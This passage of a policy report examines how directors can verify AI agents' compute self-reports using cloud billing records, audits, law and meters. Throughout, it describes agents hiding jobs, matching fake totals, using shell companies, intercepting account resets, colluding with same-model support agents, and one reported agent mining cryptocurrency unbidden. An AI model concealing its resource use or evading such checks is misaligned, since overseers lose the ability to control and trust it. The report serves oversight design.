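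Neither report automatically covers metering. The provider writes the description of the system that the accounting firm will examine, and it can leave out how usage is measured and billed. A SOC 2 report limited to security might show that few employees can alter usage data, but not that the meter counts correctly. The checker has to read the description to see whether it explicitly includes usage measurement and billing. Even if it does, the accounting firm's opinion is about the provider's controls in general, not about whether one customer's hours were recorded correctly in a given month.

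Newer standards for AI services also emphasize security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) call for independent assessments at least once a year and support audits of logging, identity controls and the separation between customers. Someone who can get around these controls may be able to change a usage record.

### When the same AI keeps both records

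Comparing a provider's records with its customer's is less useful if AI systems also run the provider's metering and customer support, and even less useful if those systems use the same model as the customer's agents. Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's models, so a provider and its customer could easily end up using the same one. This risk is so far theoretical, with no documented pattern.

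The provider's record can fail as a check even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose the organization's agents and the provider's agents run on the same model, each side writes a program to count hours on servers that several jobs share, and both programs contain the same mistake. The two totals agree, so the checker finds nothing to investigate. If each record is wrong on one job in 100 and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one job in 10,000. If half the errors in each record are the same errors, caused by a flaw in the shared model, both will be wrong on about one job in 200.

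An agent could also ask the provider to correct the organization's recorded usage downward by falsely claiming that a server was faulty. A support agent based on the same model might be unusually likely to accept the claim. The two could also cooperate deliberately, though that is more speculative. Even without bad intent, an agent that maintains the provider's billing software could disable part of it by misreading a routine instruction, much as OpenAI's agents did with their safety monitoring.

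The risk is probably lower for the basic count of hours than for corrections. A conventional program can count hours without using a model, and the provider's managers would eventually notice a large loss of revenue. A checker can ask the provider which AI systems can change usage records and whether a person approves corrections. It would also help if the provider used a model from a different developer for this work, although models from different developers may still share some faults.

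### Remedies and their costs

A provider could have a named employee sign each reply, with legal penalties for knowingly false replies. The penalties would also cover omissions if the question is exact enough that leaving something out makes the answer false, such as how many accelerator-hours the provider supplied to all accounts linked to the organization. The scheme would be cheap to run, but it would not prevent honest mistakes, and severe penalties might lead providers to hedge their answers or refuse to reply.

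An outside auditor could repeat the 2014 experiment by renting servers for known periods and checking the bills. At the earlier price of $24 an hour for eight accelerators, 300 one-hour rentals would cost $7,200. If the meter was wrong on 1 percent of such rentals, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But the auditor would be an ordinary customer, so the test would not reveal special treatment for a company in which the provider holds shares.

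To find special treatment, the auditor has to sample the servers at the provider's site, because a sample from the usage file can't include servers that the provider left out. Suppose the provider omitted 52 servers from the file, about as many as the unexplained hours in June would fill. If the site held only this customer's 2,552 servers, the auditor would need to inspect about 140 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was omitted. At a site with 12,500 servers, the auditor would need to inspect about 700. Most of those would belong to other customers, who may object to the inspection.

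The electricity company's meter can provide a check on the provider's records. The company needs accurate readings for its own billing and usually has no stake in the provider's customers. Its meter is already in place, so the record costs almost nothing to obtain. That record could expose a provider that left out half a building, but it is too coarse to show 52 missing servers. Finding those would take meters on individual racks. With four servers to a rack, the June example would require 625 meters, and an outside party would have to install and inspect them with the provider's permission.

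A small organization could not pay for most of this, and a large provider would have little reason to let in the organization's auditor. The organization would gain more if the provider added metering to its annual SOC report, because one examination would then serve all customers, who would share the cost.

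## Who may see the records, and how confidentiality can be kept

A checker can't use an accurate record if the provider refuses to share it. Customers also often have legitimate reasons to object, because a competitor could learn a good deal about a customer's plans from its usage records.

### What the records give away

If a rival obtained the June records of the research organization that rents 20,000 accelerators, the usage file would show how many machines the organization had, and power or network readings would show when its large training run ended. A rival that worked out that the run took 7.0 million GPU-hours and guessed a utilization of 40 percent could estimate the training compute at about 10^25 FLOP. It could not learn the model's design, because a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens needs about as much computing as one with 200 billion parameters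 trained on 8.3 trillion. But the size and end date of the run would suggest roughly how capable the next model might be and when to expect it.

The capacity an organization rents to serve users reveals other plans. A company usually rents machines near its expected users before it launches a product, so a jump in rentals in Frankfurt suggests a European launch. After the launch, the daily rise and fall in traffic shows roughly which time zones the users live in. An AI-run organization may keep a separate sub-account for each client, in which case the sub-account names amount to a client list.

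Billing data also contains the provider's secrets, such as discounts. The sample FOCUS row gave a public price of $69.00 an hour and an effective cost of $46.00, which shows that the customer paid a third less than the list price. Other customers could use that in their own negotiations. A checker who only wants to count hours doesn't need the prices, so the provider can leave those columns out.

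Several of the largest providers compete with their customers, which makes it awkward for them to hold this information. A provider already has the usage file, so a check based on that file gives it no new information. But if the check requires extra telemetry or a classifier that labels jobs as training, a provider that sells its own models would gain a log of a rival's training runs. Adding up totals across providers causes a similar problem, because if Amazon did this for Anthropic, it would have to see how much Anthropic rents from Google. An accounting firm that sells no models would be a better choice to add up the totals.

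The directors can also make it harder for their own agents to hide a job by collecting the agents' report before showing them the provider's file. Agents who see the file first can copy its totals, so the two will always agree. They would still have to assign the hidden job's hours to some declared project, but they would know exactly how many hours to cover.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside party can study confidential material and publish only its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the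 redacted material.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

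The arrangement did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR based the review partly on a private version of Anthropic's report.

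Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have chosen the same one. A count of GPU-hours leaves less room for interpretation, so readers would need to take less on trust in a published conclusion about it.

The directors of an AI-run organization are entitled to see its records in full, so redaction is an issue only when the result goes to investors, regulators or the public. People rather than the AI agents should decide what to remove, because the agents could hide a discrepancy by calling it a trade secret. The contract should also give the checker the right, which METR had, to disclose that a redaction took place and whether it mattered.

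### What the law allows

The first obstacle to seeing a provider's records is usually its contract with the customer. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) reviews the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which mostly protect content, such as the code and data a customer stores. Amazon promises not to access or use this content without the customer's consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and answers requests only if they come through a valid legal process. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

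Usage records fall largely outside these promises, because the provider creates them for its own business. A large customer may have negotiated a confidentiality clause that covers them too. Owners who expect to want an outside check can add a clause at the start that authorizes the provider to answer a named auditor.

#### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what providers may disclose. It covers companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public over a network, which probably includes those that rent out accelerators. The limits differ between content and other records, and between private and government recipients.

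| | To a private party, such as an auditor | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as code, data and messages | With the customer's consent, or under another narrow exception | With consent, or usually a warrant |
| Other records, such as hours, machine types and payments | Allowed even without consent, unless a contract forbids it | With consent, a subpoena for basic details, or a court order or warrant for the rest |

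A private auditor therefore faces fewer legal obstacles than a federal agency. A provider that may send a usage file to an accounting firm is not allowed to volunteer the same file to the government, except in special cases such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. An agency with a subpoena can obtain basic details, including the customer's name, the length and type of service, and the means of payment. To get a court order that covers more, it has to present specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator that wants monthly figures from every large customer has no such investigation, so it would need the customers' consent or a new law.

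The organization is the provider's customer, so its directors can consent to the release of its records. But an AI agent may hold the administrator's credential, and the provider could mistake the agent's refusal for the organization's. The contract should name the people who can sign for the organization.

#### Compelled monitoring and the US Constitution

Lu argues that if the US government forced providers to monitor their customers, the Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't protect records of how much compute a customer bought and used. The amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu draws an analogy to *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court applied this principle to dialed telephone numbers that the telephone company recorded for its own business purposes. The amendment would still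 protect encrypted content, since the customer has deliberately concealed it.

The second half of that argument is less certain, because courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court's later decisions on mobile phones give more weight to how much sensitive information a technology holds and how hard it is to live without.

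The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that searches for its own purposes, but it does apply if the company searches mainly to help the government. Providers already count hours for their own billing. As far as the public knows, they do not examine the models their customers train, so if a new law required them to, they would struggle to argue that they were doing it for their own purposes.

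Automatic workload classification could also lead to disputes over warrants. In cases about images of child abuse, federal appeals courts have disagreed over whether investigators need a warrant to open a file that a provider's software flagged but no employee viewed. An agency might face the same dispute if it opened a customer's files without a warrant because software had classified the workload as AI training.

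Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts tend to accept a duty to disclose facts that are undisputed and easy to supply. Lu expects that a duty to report usage, or training runs above a compute threshold, would pass this test. A duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes is more doubtful, because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu thinks a duty to build tools for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made that argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the court never fully resolved the question.

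These limits apply to the government and do not stop owners from obtaining their own organization's records. Under them, a reporting law would be easiest to defend if it covered hours and chips, and hardest if it covered purpose, which the provider's records reveal least about.

#### European data protection and bank secrecy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. An entry in an activity log may be personal data, because it can name an employee or contain an internet address that leads to one, but a company's total server hours are not. If an entry is personal data, the provider needs a legal basis for sharing it, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest, and should share no more than the purpose requires. In an AI-run organization, most entries would name AI agents, which have no rights under the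 regulation. The provider could replace the few human names with codes before it sends the log.

Banks have long worked under similar constraints. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal client information, except where they have a legal duty to inform courts or authorities. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by their bank. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which requires federal agencies to get the customer's consent or use a formal legal process to obtain records. The act protects individuals and small partnerships, but not corporations. Other US laws require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious activity, and a bank may not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report.

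Bank secrecy does not prevent ordinary audits, because the client authorizes the bank to answer the auditor. An AI-run organization can likewise authorize its compute provider to answer. Compute has no counterpart to the suspicious activity report, however, so a provider that notices something odd in a customer's usage generally has no duty to tell anyone.

### Five ways to obtain the record

#### The overseers hold the paying account

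Large cloud companies let a customer group several accounts under one that pays for them all. AWS calls the paying account the management account and the others member accounts. The directors open the management account themselves, protect its login with physical security keys held by people, and give the agents a member account. They can set a rule that stops the member account from leaving the group. They send the usage file and a copy of the activity log to storage the agents cannot access, where the checker reads both.

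The directors' access to the provider's records gives the checker the fullest view, including prices and every account in the group. The directors need no permission from the provider, because they are the customer. The usage file does not expose the organization's code or data, so the directors can show it to an outside checker without much risk to either.

The agents could regain control through routine administration. If they run the organization's email, they could request a new password for the management account and intercept the reset email, so the recovery address has to be on a system they do not manage. A busy director might also hand the account to an agent because approving bills is tedious. The arrangement does not cover an account that an agent opens with another provider. In an existing organization, the directors would have to move the old accounts into the group, and they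 could easily overlook one.

#### The auditor gets read-only access

A director creates a login that lets the auditor view billing data and logs but not change anything. The auditor signs in at the provider's own web address, selects the months to examine and downloads the files. The auditor can return at any time without warning, which helps when charges arrive late.

How much an auditor's login reveals depends on its permissions. A login limited to billing shows hours and prices, but one that can read everything may also let the auditor open stored files. A competitor who stole the login could follow the organization's computing from day to day.

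The main weakness is that whoever grants access also sets its limits. An agent with administrator rights could leave out one account, and the auditor would see a file that looked complete. The agent could also revoke access during a hidden job and restore it afterwards, although both changes would appear in the management log, which customers cannot switch off. The auditor can reduce these risks by asking a director to grant access from the paying account and by reviewing the permissions at each visit.

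#### The provider sends a confirmation

The third route copies the procedure that auditors use with banks.

1. The checker chooses a period and writes the question, such as how many accelerator-hours, by type of chip, the provider supplied to the organization and to every account linked to it.
2. A director signs a consent form.
3. The checker finds the provider's contact details independently and sends the question and the consent.
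4. The provider verifies the consent with the director, searches its records and replies only to the checker.
5. The checker compares the reply with the organization's report and asks about any difference.

The provider reveals only what is needed to answer the question. For June, the reply could be one line stating 14.4 million H100-hours, with no prices or project names. Because the provider searches all its customer accounts, it can also find one that the agents left out of the group or hid from the auditor's login.

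The provider can include only the accounts it can link to the organization. If an agent had rented servers through a shell company, an honest reply could still be incomplete. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Banks routinely answer such requests, but cloud companies do not appear to have a standard form for them, and a small customer may wait a long time. A contract can set a deadline and a fee.

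#### The law requires a report

A law can require providers to report certain customers to an agency. The provider adds up each customer's usage, compares the total with a threshold and sends the agency the details the law specifies. The customer's agents cannot withhold consent or intercept the report.

The organization's owners may never see the report either, since an agency that collects trade secrets usually has to keep them confidential. Customers below the threshold do not appear in the report, and a large customer can stay below it by dividing its work among several providers. Holding many companies' secrets in one place would also make the agency an attractive target for thieves.

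#### The provider answers yes or no

A provider can help a checker without revealing the customer's total by answering whether it supplied more than a given amount. In the June example, the organization's report and the outage log together account for 14.1 million GPU-hours. If the checker is willing to leave 50,000 hours unexplained, equal to about 69 chips running all month, it can ask whether the provider supplied more than 14.15 million. The provider would answer yes, which gives the checker grounds to request the full file. If the answer had been no, the provider could have kept the file confidential.

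A series of answers can reveal the total even if each answer reveals little. Someone who knows only that the total lies between zero and 16 million hours can halve the range with each question and find the total to within 100,000 hours in eight questions. The provider should therefore limit the number of questions. The checker should keep the threshold secret, because an agent that knew the threshold could keep a hidden job just small enough to pass.

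Lu points to privacy-preserving technologies that could let a regulator learn only whether a customer is complying. With an established technique called a secure sum, several providers could add up a customer's usage without showing one another their figures. If three providers supplied 14.4 million, 3.0 million and 0.6 million GPU-hours, they could compute the total of 18 million without disclosing their individual figures to one another.

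1. The checker picks a secret random number, say 52.7 million, and sends it to the first provider.
2. The first provider adds its 14.4 million and passes 67.1 million to the second.
3. The second adds its 3.0 million and passes on 70.1 million.
4. The third adds its 0.6 million and returns 70.7 million to the checker.
5. The checker subtracts 52.7 million and gets the total, 18.0 million.

In a real version, the numbers would start again from zero at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that their size revealed nothing. The checker learns only the total, and no provider learns another's figure, although the first and third providers could work out the second's by comparing the numbers they sent and received. The method also depends on the providers entering honest figures, and it leaves out any provider that the checker does not know about.

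### Reporting schemes for compute providers

Most proposals for using providers' records rely on reporting required by law, and their aim differs from that of an owner's audit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government set a compute threshold high enough to leave out ordinary customers. Providers would verify who was behind the accounts above it and report those that posed a high risk. The scheme was meant to give the government early warning of dangerous models and to close gaps in export controls.

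As Lu notes, Egan and Heim recognized that customers could evade the scheme. A customer could split a large project into pieces below the threshold, much as money launderers split cash deposits. It could also use a shell company, stolen identity papers or an account that someone else had already verified.

#### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made part of this idea law by requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models had the relevant capabilities.

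The rule rested on two executive orders, one from the first Trump administration and one that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and Lu still described the rule as a draft that autumn. Even in force, it would have covered only foreign customers. The government also would not have learned from it how much a customer had left out of its reports, because the rule did not require the provider to compare its records with them.

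#### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", which are closer to a bank statement. The audits are meant to enforce possible limits on how much computing power from American chips foreign cloud companies may supply to certain customers. The provider would go through four steps.

1. It gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, with telemetry where available.
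2. It estimates the FLOP for each job, with an assumed utilization if it has not measured one.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals, with supporting records, to the government or an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They suggest limiting it to customers above a set number of GPU-hours in countries where the risk of prohibited uses is high. To catch customers who spread their work across providers, they propose a platform where providers share information, modeled on the one US financial institutions use against fraud. The accredited auditors do not exist yet because the United States has no accreditation system for them.

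An owner could use the same records, but would ask for the hours instead of a total in FLOP, because a total could hide a gap like the one in June. Six months is also a long wait, because the built-in AWS and Azure activity logs for the first three months would have expired by then.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips but mostly did not cover renting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had held since 2009 that they did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

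The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Systems that recommend products or posts to online users are exempt.

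Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them:

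989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

TPP measures capacity, not the amount of work done. A customer with 700 H100s would stay below the threshold even if it ran them all year and performed about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share resources as a unified whole, so a customer that rented 700 chips at each of two unconnected sites would apparently also stay below it.

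Data centers that were already supplying more than this to the listed companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

To comply, a data center has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, including through indirect ownership, and how much capacity each group of companies has. A provider that keeps such information could give a more complete reply to an owner's request for confirmation, but the rule does not entitle an owner to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from getting around US export restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.)

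Customer checks also have support within the industry. Lu lists a 2023 article by Microsoft's Brad Smith among those in favor of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and Microsoft called for them again in December 2026.

All these schemes aim at foreign access or dangerous models, and none checks an organization's self-report for its owners. If the research organization in the June example were American, the November rule would not restrict its rentals, no matter how many chips its agents kept out of their report. Its directors would have to get the provider's record themselves, through the paying account, an auditor's login or a contract clause.

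## Computing that the provider's record misses

A provider's record covers only the accounts that the provider can link to the organization. In the June example, the checker found the unexplained 300,000 GPU-hours because the agents had used machines in a linked account. If they had rented the same 417 chips from a second cloud company, their report would have matched the first provider's record apart from the outages, and the checker would have had no reason to look further.

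### Rented computing outside the known account

An undisclosed rental still costs money (about $600,000 a month for the 417 chips), so the directors can search the organization's bank and card statements for payments to cloud companies, resellers and unfamiliar suppliers. An agent could keep a rental off those statements by using promotional credits, persuading a business partner to rent the machines, or paying in cryptocurrency, which the ROME agent mined without being told to.

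Traffic logs from the known provider may also help reveal a second cloud, because agents that use one usually have to send it data or commands. But many ordinary websites run on the large clouds, so a connection to one of them is weak evidence. Steady traffic to a small GPU cloud that the organization has never mentioned would be more suspicious.

Some companies rent out machines that they do not operate. Palazzolo, Ma and colleagues, in *The Race to Rent Out Nvidia Chips in the Cloud Intensifies*, describe how Together AI leased servers from cloud providers and rented them to its own customers. The cloud provider's customer is then the reseller, so if a director asks the provider about an organization that rents this way, the provider may truthfully reply that it has no such customer. The reseller can give the organization's name and hours, and the provider can confirm that the reseller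 had enough machines to supply those hours. A checker needs both replies, since a reseller's letter alone would be the kind of evidence that failed in the Wirecard case.

AI services sold by the token are harder to compare with a report on computing, because the bill lists tokens rather than chips. Suppose the agents buy a trillion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 280,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 20 percent utilization. The purchase would hide nearly as much computing as the June gap. But sellers of the leading commercial models seldom publish the parameter count or the utilization, so the checker usually can't do this calculation. It is more practical to require the agents to report how many tokens they bought, which the checker can compare with the seller's bill.

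Specialists disagree about whose computing it is when a cloud company sells access to another company's model. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing the largest AI developers use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI had to decide whether to count the chips behind those sales as the developers' own. The decision may change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent. The estimates do not include the customers who buy the tokens.

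### Splitting work across providers

Splitting a large deposit into smaller ones is an old way to avoid attention from banks. A customer with $45,000 in cash might deposit $9,000 at each of five banks to stay below the American reporting threshold of $10,000. This is a crime called structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly. A bank has to add up the cash that a customer brings in on the same day, but it can't see what the customer deposits at other banks.

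Renting from several cloud providers is legal and common. Companies do it to get better prices or to keep working when one provider has an outage, so the practice alone is not a sign of concealment.

A large training run is hard to split among providers because its chips exchange a lot of data, and links between providers are much slower than links inside a data center. Methods for training across distant sites reduce this traffic, and Ansari counts them among the main threats to governance based on compute. AI agents can be split without such methods because each session can run independently. The 52 servers in the June example could be spread across ten providers, five or six at each, and the agents would work about as well. An owner looking for hidden agents therefore has more reason to worry about splitting than a regulator looking for a very large training run.

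According to Ansari, Egan and Heim proposed that each provider keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. The provider could do this without seeing the customer's code or data. A warning at half the threshold would catch a customer who divides its work between two providers, but not one who divides it among ten.

Providers can catch the second customer only by sharing information. American banks can already do so under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from liability when they exchange information about suspected money laundering. The platform that Avellar and Grunewald propose would give cloud companies something similar. The providers would first have to know who ultimately owns each account. Sharing customers' computing volumes could also raise antitrust concerns, so a neutral body might have to collect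 the figures. If the scheme were voluntary, a customer with something to hide could choose a provider that had not joined.

The directors of an AI-run organization can do a simpler version themselves by writing to every large provider, including those the organization says it doesn't use, to ask whether it has any account linked to the organization. A dozen letters would cover much of the market for rented accelerators, though not the many small GPU clouds.

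Nvidia may be collecting part of this information for its own reasons. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia requires specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. The requirement would fit the company's past practice. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes chief executive Jensen Huang as having always watched closely how Nvidia divides chips among its cloud customers. Sellers of Nvidia's chips have also told neoclouds that they will supply no GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting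 to Chinese firms*.

If the report about customer lists is accurate, Nvidia could notice when a customer appears on several neoclouds' lists. But the lists would show the capacity neoclouds expect to rent out, not the hours customers later use. They would also leave out other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia also has no duty to answer questions from an organization's directors.

### Developers that use a parent company's machines

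An organization that owns its hardware may have no provider to ask. Epoch AI distinguishes the largest AI developers that rent computing from those that use a parent company's machines. It measures their computing in H100 equivalents, converting each chip to a number of H100s by its peak speed in 8-bit operations.

| Developer | Computing at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Who owns most of the machines |
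|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Outside providers, in 2026 mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Outside providers, in 2025 mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |

SpaceXAI, the AI developer within SpaceX, also gets most of its computing from its parent.

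The estimates are better for OpenAI than for DeepMind, partly because renting computing leaves evidence outside the company. Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed. It made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, and got 1.64 million, within 6 percent of the first figure. The methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the one from power.

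DeepMind does not rent its computing from an outside provider. To estimate how much it uses, Epoch AI started from the chips that Google owns and from a statement by the chief financial officer of Google's parent, Alphabet, that around half of its AI computing served Google Cloud. Epoch AI then estimated DeepMind's share of each half, which it says involved "significant guesswork". DeepMind's share of the total could be from 32 to 67 percent. As a result, the top of DeepMind's range in the table is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI.

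Google has much better internal figures than these because it has to schedule jobs on its own machines. But an in-house cloud doesn't provide an outside record. If DeepMind's report didn't match Google's meter, Google's managers could resolve the difference without telling anyone. An error would shift costs between departments without changing the company's total. In an AI-run organization, the same agents might also maintain the meter and write the report.

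An internal meter can still help people inside the company, as Alibaba's firewall did in the ROME case. Directors can put a separate team in control of the meter and deny the reporting agents access to it. If the same meter also measures the use of machines the company rents to the public, customers may find some of its faults.

### DeepSeek's training figures

A dispute over the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how hard it is to check a report on computing when nobody outside the company has metered its use. In the paper on its V3 model, released in December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training took just under 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.6 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* notes that the figure covered only the official training run, and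 DeepSeek itself said that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

Outsiders can check whether the reported figures are consistent. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* starts from DeepSeek's statement that the cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens. That is about 180,000 GPU-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would need 2.66 million GPU-hours. The reported total is slightly higher because it includes later stages of training.

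The model's design gives a second check. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at roughly six operations per parameter per token, the run required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2.66 million hours, H800s could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format, so the run would have needed about 35 percent utilization, which is plausible. The actual utilization was probably lower, because DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed.

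Both checks support the claim that the declared hours were enough to train the declared model, but they don't show how much other computing DeepSeek did. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and often shared computing with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The declared run would have taken about 57 days on 2,048 chips, or about 4 percent of that fleet. DeepSeek's figure and the SemiAnalysis estimate can both be right, because the figure covers a single run and the estimate covers all the chips available. A checker with a provider's usage file for the whole fleet could have asked what the other 96 percent was being used for.

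Less is known about DeepSeek's next major model, V4. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior American official said that V4 was trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, possibly in violation of export controls, and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the V4 report, unlike the V3 report, does not name the chips DeepSeek used. The official's statement remains an allegation, and without DeepSeek's cooperation, outsiders have no usage record that could confirm or refute it.

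### What other companies know about owned hardware

Even an organization that owns all its machines has to deal with outside companies to buy, house, power and finance them.

| Who holds the record | What it contains | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors, server builders and resellers | Sales, shipping papers and serial numbers | A buyer received a certain number of chips | Whether the buyer kept them and how much it used them |
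| Vendors' support staff | Warranty claims, repairs and software licenses | Certain machines were in service on certain dates | Machines that never needed support |
| Colocation companies, which house machines that customers own | Contracts, power readings and visitor logs | How much power the customer could draw and who entered | Which chips the customer installed and what they did |
| Electricity companies | Meter readings | A rough ceiling on the number of chips running | Power from generators, and what used the electricity |
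| Network carriers | Leased lines and traffic volumes | A site is connected and moves a certain amount of data | Computing that needs little outside traffic |
| Lenders | Lists of chips that secure a loan, and any inspection reports | The lender accepted those chips as security | Chips that the organization bought without a loan |
| Insurers | Lists and values of insured equipment | What the organization declared | Equipment that it did not insure |

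A checker using lenders' or insurers' records has to consider what each company wants to know. A lender wants proof that the chips behind its loan exist, so it is likely to look for invented chips but not hidden ones. Some financial backers also care about rentals. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), Nvidia guarantees certain neoclouds a minimum revenue on their GPU capacity and takes a share of what they earn above it. Nvidia therefore has a reason to check how much those neoclouds earn, but its checks would not help with an organization that uses its own chips and rents none of them out.

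#### Chip sales and monitoring software

Sales records show how many chips an organization bought, which sets an upper limit on the GPU-hours its own machines can supply. The directors are entitled to ask each known supplier for a list of what the organization bought, and can compare that list with payments from its bank account.

An outsider would find it harder to trace the chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, and some from a large network of small resellers supplied by a few distributors. An auditor can trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. Resale also makes the vendor's list of buyers out of date. Faisal reports that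 thousands of Nvidia B300 chips intended for data centers with Chinese tenants appeared on the resale market after the November rule on remote access.

Monitoring software can supply the missing information about use. In late 2025, Nvidia announced a service that collects readings from a customer's GPUs, including power draw and utilization, and displays them on a portal that Nvidia hosts. The service is optional, and the customer installs the program that sends the readings, so an agent that controls the servers could leave the program off some of them or stop it from running. Directors using the service as a check would have to compare its list of machines with the purchase records and investigate any machine that stops sending readings.

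#### The Super Micro case

Inspectors can also visit the machines, but a criminal case from 2026 shows how a seller or owner might deceive them. In March, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China without a license. One co-founded the server builder Super Micro, another managed its Taiwan office, and the third was an outside broker.

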